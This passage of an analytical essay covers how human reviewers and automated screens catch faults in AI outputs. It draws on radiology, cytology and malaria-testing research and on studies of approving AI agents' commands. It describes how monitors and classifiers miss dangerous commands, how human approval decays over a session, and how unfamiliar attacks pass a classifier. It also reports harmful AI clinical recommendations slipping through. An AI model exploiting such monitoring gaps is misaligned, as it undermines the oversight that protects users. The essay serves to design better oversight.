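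In 2005, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. False alarms fell as targets became rarer, and in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) attributes much of the effect to people demanding stronger evidence before they report a rare target.

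This is partly sensible, because even an ideal reviewer would miss more faults when faults are rare. Suppose, as usual, that a missed fault costs $2,000 and blocking a sound output costs $100. By the slope rule, when 1% of cases are faulty, the reviewer should block only on evidence about five times as common in faulty cases as in sound ones. When half are faulty, evidence a hundred times weaker is enough. But people also stop searching sooner when faults are rare, and so miss faults they would have recognised.

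Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in experts. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of scans with cancer only slightly, from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in one session of about three hours.

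| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the study session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Besides the difference in prevalence, the readers knew that the session was a study, which Evans and colleagues argue should have made them less careful, if anything. According to Wolfe, cytologists reading cervical smears and newly trained airport screeners show similar effects.

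Each kind of fault also has its own prevalence. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a game whose players look for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So even if one in twelve outputs in a review queue is faulty, reviewers may overlook a type of fault that appears once in a thousand outputs.

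### Approving one command after another

People who approve an AI agent's commands also miss dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, the two-stage check described earlier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

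Anthropic published these figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code and a mistake would not have harmed them, so they may have been less careful than real users. The fall within a session may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click without reading get there sooner. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in this test.

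Real users do seem to refuse very little. They approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. Since nearly all commands are harmless, we can take 97% as a rough specificity. With a sensitivity of 13.6% and a review fee of $20, the edges of the review band are

lower edge = (20 + 3) / (272 + 3) = 8.4%

upper edge = (97 − 20) / (97 + 1,728) = 4.2%

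The lower edge of the band is above the upper edge, so the band is empty. At any fault probability, either passing or blocking the command costs less than asking this reviewer, whose answer is worth at most about $10. After 50 prompts, it is worth at most $2. At the same fee and specificity, a reviewer needs a sensitivity of at least 24% to be worth using. A reviewer with the classifier's sensitivity of 89% would be worth using for fault probabilities from 1.3% to 24%.

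Clicking on a prompt costs much less than $20, but even if reviews were free, the band would run only from 1.1% to 5.3%. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an ordinary command has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, which is far below the band.

### Sending fewer cases can find more faults

The 13.6% applies to people who approve commands one after another, nearly all of them harmless. In the earlier Claude Code example, about one in six actions the classifier blocked was dangerous. Someone who reviewed only the blocked actions would see faults often and might catch a much larger share of them.

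We can estimate the size of this effect using the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, with the bell-curve scores. We assume that the reviewer misses faults at the rates in Wolfe's 2005 experiment, and that the miss rate changes smoothly between the three prevalences he tested.

| Outputs sent to review | Share that are faulty | Reviewer's miss rate | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
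| 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 70 |
| 1,870 | 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 1,080 | 8% | 17% | 75 |
| 540 | 15% | 14% | 70 |
| 270 | 26% | 11% | 62 |

Reviewing the 540 most suspicious outputs finds as many faults as reviewing all 10,000. Sending the reviewer more than about 2,000 outputs finds almost no additional faults at first and then lowers the number found, because the extra fault-free outputs make the reviewer miss faults that the screen had already flagged.

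The cheapest cut-off changes too. Ignoring false alarms, a perfect reviewer should get 1,080 outputs, and one who always catches about 84% of faults should get about 970. If the miss rate varies as in the table, the best number is only about 770. To find the cheapest cut-off, a team should compare the total cost at several cut-offs, measuring its reviewers' sensitivity at each one. Putting the measured sensitivity into the threshold formula and adjusting the cut-off until it matches the formula's result would still send too many outputs, because the formula counts the fee for each extra review but not its effect on the rest of the queue.

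In this example, sending 770 outputs instead of 1,080 saves only about $2,600, because total cost changes slowly near the best cut-off. The saving could be larger or smaller for real AI outputs, since the miss rates come from volunteers looking for tools.

### What reviewers infer from the screen

Reviewers may also decide differently when they know a case has been deferred to them. The simulations of decision referral and CoDoC reused decisions clinicians had made without AI, which assumes they would decide deferred cases the same way.

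In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians. Selective prediction means that an AI withholds some predictions and leaves those decisions to a person. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. About half the clinicians saw every AI prediction. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The researchers used the true diagnoses to identify and withhold every wrong prediction, and they also withheld a few correct ones.

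The results for the predictions chosen for withholding were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed was still 11 percentage points higher than without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not one.

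A change of this size can decide whether review is worthwhile. With our costs, the review band runs from 4.2% to 5.9% if we use the clinicians' accuracy without AI, but it is empty if we use their accuracy on deferred decisions.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, which suggests that experience helps, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. A team that defers AI outputs should measure its reviewers' accuracy on outputs the reviewers know are deferred. It could also try showing them the fault probability, as MASAI did with its scores, instead of telling them only that the screen was inconclusive.

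A lopsided screen can also lead people to ignore its correct advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in Britain, most with little medical knowledge, to diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. One AI was trained on equal numbers of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

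When a participant was wrong and the AI was right, participants switched to the correct answer 55% of the time with the balanced AI and 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy one. They kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong 75% of the time with the dengue-heavy AI, compared with 58% with the balanced one, probably because they had noticed that the dengue-heavy AI suggested dengue too often. Yet over the session they also chose dengue more often, even before seeing its advice.

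A useful screen is right about more than half of all cases, so the effect may be weaker in practice. But in our running example, 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms, and reviewers who learn this may start to dismiss the correct flags too.

### When experts disagree about what is faulty

A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a planted command is dangerous by design. But the only reference standard for a research plan or a legal argument may be the opinions of other experts, who may disagree.

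*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts agree on proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterward, agreement was 68% where the researcher providing the label felt strongly confident, but 49% across all levels of confidence, so discussion alone was not enough to produce reliable agreement.

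For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher about which proposal is better 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as 41%, and their results could not be distinguished from guessing.

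The 77% agreement was on pairs chosen because one expert saw a clear difference, so agreement on ordinary proposals would be lower. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and one commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time would probably help with some of the disagreements, since 17% came from misreading the proposal and 9% from not knowing about earlier work. But more careful reading is unlikely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

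Agreement can still tell us something about accuracy. If two experts are each right with probability a and err independently, they agree on a two-way choice with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 77% then implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match the labels about 87% of the time. A model that matches 60% of them is right about 64% of the time. Medical statisticians use more elaborate versions of this calculation, called latent-class models, when they have several imperfect tests and no gold standard. All these calculations depend on assumptions about shared errors. If the experts share a mistaken belief, they will agree more often and appear more accurate than they are.

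### What medicine does without a gold standard

Readers of cervical smears often disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, according to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. They disagree more when the classification has more categories. A team that wants consistent labels for AI outputs should therefore start with few categories, such as "pass" and "block".

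Later events sometimes show which cases deserve a second look. In England, experts re-examined 3,759 smears that readers had originally classed as normal in women who later developed cervical cancer. *Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease* reports that the experts judged only 45% normal, found low-grade abnormalities in 21% and high-grade ones in 23%, and judged 11% inadequate. Hindsight can affect such judgments. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many breast cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person checking the old scan knows about the later cancer. After an AI incident, the people who re-examine old outputs should therefore get a mix of harmful and harmless ones, without being told which are which.

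A panel of experts needs a rule for combining its opinions. A standard that requires only one vote is more sensitive but less specific than one that requires all the votes. *Smear misclassification in a cervical cancer screening programme*, a Danish study, counted certain findings as present if at least one of two pathologists reported them. In a Polish audit described in *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, all three experts agreed that a smear was unfit for evaluation in only three of 48 cases.

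When faults are rare, the specificity of the standard matters more. Suppose an expert with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity labels our 10,000 outputs. The expert labels 90 of the 100 faults correctly and 198 sound outputs as faulty. A perfect screen would flag only 90 of these 288 "faults", so its sensitivity would appear to be 31%. If a second expert, who is equally accurate and errs independently, has to confirm each fault, 81 real faults and about four false ones remain. The perfect screen's measured sensitivity is then 95%, but the second expert has to read 288 outputs. A team whose screen appears to miss most faults should therefore check the labels before replacing the screen.

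### Planted faults and other remedies

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on people's vigilance to make medical AI safe, so telling reviewers to pay more attention is unlikely to be enough.

Planting known faults in the queue makes faults less rare and measures how many the reviewers catch. Wolfe's group tried this with luggage images. Into a set of 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target, they inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained one. They told people whether their answers in those blocks were right. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, although they raised more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the group tested seven remedies, and only this one improved detection of rare targets.

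The benefit fades within a few dozen cases, so a team has to keep planting faults. The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. In another of the group's experiments, adding frequent water bottles as targets did not help people find rare guns.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, hoped that planted cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. They tested mostly students on simulated images. Either two people read each image, or one person did and the time saved was used for planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With blurry spots that resembled tumours, the planted cases raised detection but also nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. People were no better at distinguishing targets from harmless spots, so Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial.

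More false alarms may be acceptable when each one costs little. Suppose planted faults affected reviewers as much as the study session affected the radiologists, reducing misses by 18 percentage points and increasing false alarms by 7. At our costs, this would be worthwhile if more than about 2% of the real outputs in the queue were faulty, leaving aside the time spent on the planted ones. In our example, the benefit would also justify that time. Adding 100 planted faults to the queue of 1,080 would cost $2,000 in reviews and, by the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, help the reviewer catch about three more real faults, worth $6,000 in total.

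Rotating reviewers before they tire could prevent some of the decline seen in Anthropic's testers. But even if reviewers stayed at the testers' early rate of 17%, a review in our example would be worth at most $13, still less than the fee.

Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) shows that people make far fewer of these errors if they can correct their last response. Chen and Howe note that this did not help in harder searches. An undo button might therefore help a reviewer who clicks too quickly on a dangerous command, but it is less likely to help one who overlooks a subtle bug. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same, though how often a target appeared still had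 the stronger effect.

Another option is to ask fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may just need changes more often.

A second reader adds little if both readers miss the same faults. In Wolfe's experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Testers and a classifier also tended to miss the same commands in Anthropic's study. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, while we would expect about 16 if their misses were independent. Asking a person to approve everything the classifier allows would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the person would also have had to read every harmless command it allowed.

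Model reviewers don't tire, but they do have biases. In the *TASTE* study, reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved consistently.

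A model reviewer therefore works well for faults that are easy to define, such as a command that deletes a database. For judgements like those in *TASTE*, agreement between several confident experts is better evidence than a model's verdict, though it takes much more expert time.

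## How can faults among unreviewed outputs be counted?

A team that reviews only flagged outputs can find all of its screen's false alarms but can't find the faults the screen missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the screen flagged 1,080, including 90 of the 100 faulty ones. Every fault the reviewers find is one that the screen caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. The true figure is 90%, because the other ten faults are among the 8,920 outputs that the screen passed.

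### Verification bias and its correction

Medical researchers call it verification bias when a test's result influences who gets the reference standard. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a cut-off, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

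Reviewing some of the passed outputs isn't enough to remove the bias. Suppose the team reviews all 1,080 flagged outputs and a random tenth (892) of the passed ones, where it finds one fault. Among the reviewed outputs, the screen caught 90 of 91 faults and passed 891 of 1,881 sound outputs. These counts give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 47%, although both are really 90%.

Begg and Greenes (1983) developed the usual correction, which has three steps:

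1. Calculate the share of reviewed flagged outputs that are faulty, and multiply it by the number flagged. Here this gives 90 faults.
2. Do the same for the passed outputs. One fault in 892 reviews, multiplied by 8,920, gives 10 faults.
3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from these estimated totals. Sensitivity is 90/(90 + 10), or 90%, and specificity is 8,910/9,900, also 90%.

If the screen flags n₁ outputs and passes n₂, and reviewers find that shares a and b of these groups are faulty, the corrected sensitivity is

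Se = n₁a / (n₁a + n₂b)

The correction can reverse a conclusion. In a hypothetical example from Cronin and Vickers, 75 of 100 patients with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with a normal scan did. The biopsies found 50 cancers in the first group and five in the second. Counting only patients who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After the correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

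The method assumes that only the screen's result affects which cases are reviewed. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of faulty cases in each group is then unbiased, but not if other information about the patient also affects the choice. Reviewing outputs because users complained breaks this assumption. Suppose users complain about 20 passed outputs and reviewers find four of them faulty. Applying that 20% rate to all 8,920 passed outputs would give 1,784 missed faults and a sensitivity of 5%. Counting only the four known misses would give a sensitivity of 96%.

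### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

Complaints are still useful evidence, and medicine has a similar source in interval cancers. Toes-Zoutendijk, Kooyker and colleagues (2019), in *Incidence of interval colorectal cancer after negative result from first-round faecal immunochemical*, matched the Dutch bowel programme's records from 2014 with the national cancer registry to count cancers diagnosed between a negative stool test and the next invitation, about two years later. The programme had raised its cut-off that year because colonoscopies were scarce, so the researchers could compare two cut-offs.

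| | Cut-off 15 | Cut-off 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tests | 111,800 | 373,174 |
| Cancers found by screening | 1,102 | 2,108 |
| Interval cancers | 126 | 418 |
| Interval cancers per 10,000 negative tests | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| The same, adjusted for age | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| Sensitivity, adjusted for age | 90.5% | 82.9% |

The people tested at the lower cut-off were 72 years old on average, compared with 67 in the other group, and older people get more bowel cancer. Without the age adjustment, the higher cut-off therefore seems to have done no harm. A team that compares complaints before and after changing its cut-off can make the same mistake if its users or their tasks have changed too.

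The sensitivities are probably too high, because some missed cancers take more than two years to cause symptoms and some people die before being diagnosed. However, some interval cancers were still polyps at the time of the test, and counting these as missed cancers makes the sensitivities too low. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues cite a review that found a sensitivity of 71% in studies where everyone had a colonoscopy, whatever their stool test showed. If that figure applied to the Dutch group with the lower cut-off, the test would have missed about 450 cancers, of which only 126 were diagnosed within two years.

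For AI outputs, the equivalents are user complaints, incident reports and faults discovered later, such as a bug found months after a code change. All of them understate the misses. If users report three of the ten faults that our screen passed, its sensitivity appears to be 97%. People can't report faults they haven't noticed. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. The doctors who accepted them were unlikely to file a complaint. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions have a related weakness, since they came from sessions in which somebody had noticed the danger.

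To count faults discovered later, a team needs records that link each fault to the screen's original decision. A Polish audit, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, identified 613 cervical smears that laboratories had called negative in women who later had invasive cancer. Laboratories would not or could not hand over nearly a third of the slides. An AI team should therefore store the outputs that pass the screen as well as their scores, where privacy rules allow.

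### Rescreening negative smears

American laboratories also look for missed faults before a patient gets a result. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that its screeners call negative. The selection must include random cases and patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. When a laboratory finds a serious abnormality, it must also re-examine that patient's negative smears from the previous five years.

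The 10% rule has two aims that need different samples. Re-reading high-risk smears catches more errors, but only random rescreening can measure a laboratory's miss rate, according to CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*. In its example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 finds five more. The laboratory therefore missed 5 of 25 abnormal smears, a miss rate of 20%.

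Rescreening finds an abnormality in fewer than 1% of negative smears. After inspectors found serious problems at a Rhode Island hospital laboratory in 1993, the hospital had almost 30,000 smears re-examined, and the original result was correct in 99.4% of cases. CDC considers rescreening on that scale rarely productive and prefers to offer the women a new smear.

Re-reading a 10% sample can find only about a tenth of the faults. Wales chose to recheck every negative smear for 60 seconds. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, reports that this was as sensitive in preventing misses as re-reading 10% of smears at normal speed. For AI outputs, a cheap second model could quickly check everything the screen passes, while experts audit a random sample to estimate how many faults remain.

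Audits also underestimate misses if the auditor overlooks faults. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most laboratories using rescreening claim sensitivities well above 95%, whereas large blinded studies find about 80%. One remedy is to do the quick reading before the full one. The laboratory can then count how many of the abnormal smears found in the full reading were missed in the quick one, and correct for those misses. An AI team could similarly have auditors read a random sample of all outputs without telling them which ones the screen flagged.

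### Dividing audits between flagged and passed cases

Surveys of mental illness use a more flexible design with two phases. Everyone fills in a cheap questionnaire, and interviewers then examine people with different scores at different rates. In *Epidemiology of Alcohol Use in Late Adolescence in Greece*, 5,614 students completed the first phase. The second phase included all students in the top quarter of scores, 30% of those in the middle and 10% of those in the bottom quarter. Each student selected from the bottom quarter therefore represents ten students and is weighted accordingly. Without weighting, the survey would overstate how common illness is. *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (Alonzo and Pepe, 2003) analyses this bias and methods of removing it.

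The best way to divide examinations between test positives and test negatives depends on what the survey has to estimate. In *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994) used the Begg–Greenes formulas to find the smallest number of examinations that estimates sensitivity to a chosen precision. When 1% of people have the disease and the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, 6.2% of the people examined should be test positives. This saves 11% of the examinations compared with examining the same fraction of positives and negatives, which would make that share 1.7%. The better division saves about half the examinations when sensitivity is 30%, but the saving is negligible when sensitivity is above 80%.

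McNamee (2002), in *Optimal designs of two‐stage studies for estimation of sensitivity*, similarly found that when the disease is rare, examining equal fractions of the screen-positive and screen-negative groups is usually close to the best choice for estimating sensitivity. By the same formulas, the flagged outputs in our example, which make up 10.8% of all outputs, should get 10% of the examinations. No division of the examinations between flagged and passed outputs avoids the need to read many passed outputs.

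A two-stage check already reviews every output it flags, so the team only has to decide how many passed outputs to review as well. Shrout and Newman (1989) analysed surveys that likewise examine everyone who screens positive. They found that, for a given disease and screen, the value of using two phases depends on the cost of the screen relative to the full examination.

### What 300 clean audits show

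Suppose the team audits a random sample of 300 of the 8,920 passed outputs and finds no faults. If a share x of the passed outputs is faulty, the probability of this result is about (1 − x)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when x is about 1%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the faulty share is therefore about 1%, or about 89 missed faults. With 90 faults caught, sensitivity could be as low as 90/179, or about 50%.

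An audit is also most likely to find no faults. If only ten of the passed outputs are faulty, auditing 300 passed outputs will find none of the ten 71% of the time. A study of a home test for cervical disease reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% based on a similar audit that found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding one missed case among those examined would have reduced it to 70%.

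They also simulated the problem with 5,000 people, about 10% of whom got the reference standard. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The true value was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as imprecise as estimates from a study of 100 people who all get the reference standard.

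Auditing more outputs narrows the range slowly. The table is based on the assumptions that auditors find faults at the true rate of one in 892 and that the count of 90 caught faults is exact. The largest sample would have to come from several batches of outputs.

| Random audits of passed outputs | Faults found | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 50% | $6,000 |
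| 892 | 1 | 65% | $17,840 |
| 2,676 | 3 | 78% | $53,520 |
| 8,920 | 10 | 84% | $178,400 |

The number of audits needed depends on which level of sensitivity the team wants to rule out. With about 620 audits, the team can rule out a sensitivity of 50% if it finds no more than two faults. A screen that is 90% sensitive has a 97% chance of passing this test. To rule out 80%, the team needs about 5,700 audits with no more than eight faults, and the same screen has only an 80% chance of passing.

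These numbers depend on how rare the faults are and hardly at all on how many outputs the system produces. If a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and reviewers audit 300 of them, they could reach 5,700 audits in 19 days, provided the screen and the outputs stay the same throughout.

A team may not need to know the sensitivity so precisely. At our costs, review by a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 1%, and 300 clean audits show that the average passed output is probably below that. In general, showing this takes about 3M/r clean audits, so the number rises with the cost of a missed fault. This applies only to the average, and outputs just below the cut-off are riskier.

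### Auditing just below the cut-off

In the bell-curve model, the highest-scoring tenth of the passed outputs contains 5.4 of the ten missed faults on average. Concentrating audits there finds more faults but can make the estimate of the total less accurate. The table shows this for 300 audits, with each audit result weighted by the number of outputs it represents.

| Audits in the top tenth | Audits in the rest | Faults found, on average | Random audits that would be equally precise |
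|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 80 | 220 | 0.6 | 390 |
| 150 | 150 | 1.0 | 320 |
| 270 | 30 | 1.7 | 70 |

The estimate is most precise when 80 of the audits go to the top tenth. This division follows Neyman allocation, which for rare faults makes the number of audits in each group proportional to the group's size times the square root of its fault rate. The fault rate in the top tenth is about ten times as high as in the rest, so auditors sample the top tenth about three times as heavily.

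With 270 audits in the top tenth, the other 30 represent 8,028 outputs, or about 268 each. These 30 audits will usually find no faults, so the estimate will leave out nearly half of the missed faults. If they find one, it counts as 268 faults, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 25% or less.

The division also relies on the screen's own scores. In Majhi and colleagues' test, the first-stage classifier passed most unfamiliar kinds of attack with high confidence, so an audit of only the scores just below its cut-off would have missed them. A team should therefore keep a substantial random sample at every score, and move audits towards the cut-off only as far as earlier random audits justify. The calculation becomes harder when one audit must measure several things, such as the miss rate for each kind of fault. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* (Yang,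 Shepherd and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of optimal sampling to that situation.

### A weighted audit of clinical AI

Chen and colleagues used this kind of sampling to check an AI judge against clinicians. They gave AI systems 300 patient cases in stages, and at each stage the systems recommended tests and treatments. This produced 1,289 sequences of decisions. The AI judge, a language model, then assessed whether each decision was clinically acceptable and whether it could harm the patient.

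The researchers divided the sequences from each of three data sources into up to eight groups according to the judge's verdicts. They sampled 300 sequences in total, drawing at roughly twice the rate from groups in which the judge had found an unacceptable or potentially harmful decision. Three people with clinical backgrounds scored every decision in the sample, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The researchers weighted each sequence in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the oversampling did not inflate the estimated rate of harm.

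The judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the weighted estimate from clinicians' reviews was 23.5%. The clinicians' sample included sequences that the judge had cleared, so the estimate could be corrected for missed harm as well as false alarms.

The estimates are imprecise even though unsafe decisions were common. In the hospital data, 55.2% of the sequences that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision (confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The clinicians also often disagreed about harm. The same design would work for rare faults only with a larger sample, because 300 cases would usually contain too few faults to give a useful rate.

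### Paying for audits that the cost rule rejects

On average, a passed output in our example has a 0.11% chance of being faulty, so reviewing it saves $2.24 and costs $20. Under the cost rule, the team would never review such an output. But the team can check the fault probabilities used in the rule only by reviewing some passed outputs. Such an audit is worth its cost if it can reveal that the screen has stopped working.

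Suppose that once a year the screen starts to pass a new kind of fault, which adds 90 missed faults a day, each costing $2,000. About one in 100 passed outputs then has the new fault. Suppose also that only auditors report the fault, and that the team fixes the problem as soon as an auditor finds the first example.

| Random audits a day | Cost of audits a year | Average time to first example | Loss before then | Total |
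|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $73,000 | 10 days | $1,800,000 | $1,873,000 |
| 50 | $365,000 | 2 days | $360,000 | $725,000 |
| 300 | $2,190,000 | 8 hours | $60,000 | $2,250,000 |

Fifty audits a day is close to the best number and would make up about 4% of all reviews. If users report such faults quickly, fewer audits are enough. If the new fault is rarer but more expensive, the team needs more audits, because auditors take longer to find the first example and each day of delay can cost just as much.

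Audits also provide the labels for recalibrating the screen. A team that recalibrates using only flagged outputs has no observed fault rates below the cut-off, so it cannot tell whether the cut-off is too high. The team should set aside a fixed number of reviews for random audits before ranking the remaining cases by expected saving, because audits seldom find faults and so look like the easiest work to drop when reviewers are short of time.

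## What if faults adapt to the screen or occur together?

The cost formulas assume that faults do not adapt to the test for them. They also assume that cases are independent, so a team can calculate the cost of each one separately and add up the results. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI outputs. The first sometimes fails in medicine too, because testing can favour the microbes that a test misses.

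### Malaria parasites that escape the usual test

Most rapid malaria tests detect HRP2, a protein made by the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*. Some parasites have lost the gene for it, often along with the gene for a similar protein that can also trigger the test. People infected with these parasites tend to test negative and go untreated, so they can keep infecting others, while people with ordinary parasites get drugs. By 2023, surveys had found such parasites in 40 of the 47 countries that looked for them (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025, *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*).

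Eritrea was the first African country to abandon these tests. In 2016, 81% of malaria patients sampled at one hospital and 42% at another had parasites lacking both genes. The government withdrew the tests that year, and for six months health workers without a microscope treated suspected malaria without testing for it. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a rate of 7.6% in 2019. The fall may be partly real, but the 2019 samples came from nine other clinics because the two hospitals had too few patients.

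*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) studied 12,572 people with malaria symptoms near Ethiopia's borders and estimated that rapid tests would miss 9.7% of *falciparum* cases because the parasites had lost the HRP2 gene. These parasites had nearly identical DNA around the gap, which suggests that a single mutation had spread recently and fast. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that some parasites without the gene were circulating by 2009, before the tests were common, so testing did not create them. They also do not always take over. In Kenya, *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* (Kivecu, Mobegi and colleagues, 2026) found few of them in samples from before and after the national rollout of rapid tests.

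The World Health Organization (WHO) advises a country or region to change tests once lost genes cause false negatives in more than 5% of *falciparum* cases. To measure this, WHO's *Surveillance template protocol for pfhrp2/pfhrp3 gene deletions* (2024) has clinics give every patient with suspected malaria both the usual test and one that doesn't depend on HRP2. The default sample is 30 confirmed cases from each of ten clinics, and a laboratory then checks the genes of the parasites that only the second test found. An AI team could do the same by also running a different kind of screen on a sample of outputs and examining the cases where the two disagree.

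The alternative malaria tests can be less sensitive than the HRP2 test. In *False-negative malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Rwanda*, the HRP2 test found 89.5% of the infections seen under a microscope, and the alternative found 80.2%. On these figures, switching to the alternative finds more cases only when over 10% of infections escape the HRP2 test.

There is still good reason to act at 5%, because a country needs time to buy new tests and retrain its health workers. Watson and colleagues' model predicts that, if only HRP2 tests are used, the share of misdiagnosed cases would rise from 1% to 5% within six years in most regions of 20 countries. For that to happen, the odds of a misdiagnosis must grow by at least 32% a year. At that rate, the share would pass 10% within another three years.

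The missed cases may also be worse than average. *High prevalence and emerging positive association of kelch13 R622I and HRP2-based RDT* (Zeleke, Fola and colleagues, 2025) reports that in northern Ethiopia, infections the tests miss increasingly carry a mutation linked to drug resistance. Selection can therefore raise both the miss rate and M, the cost of a missed fault.

### A fall in chlamydia that was not real

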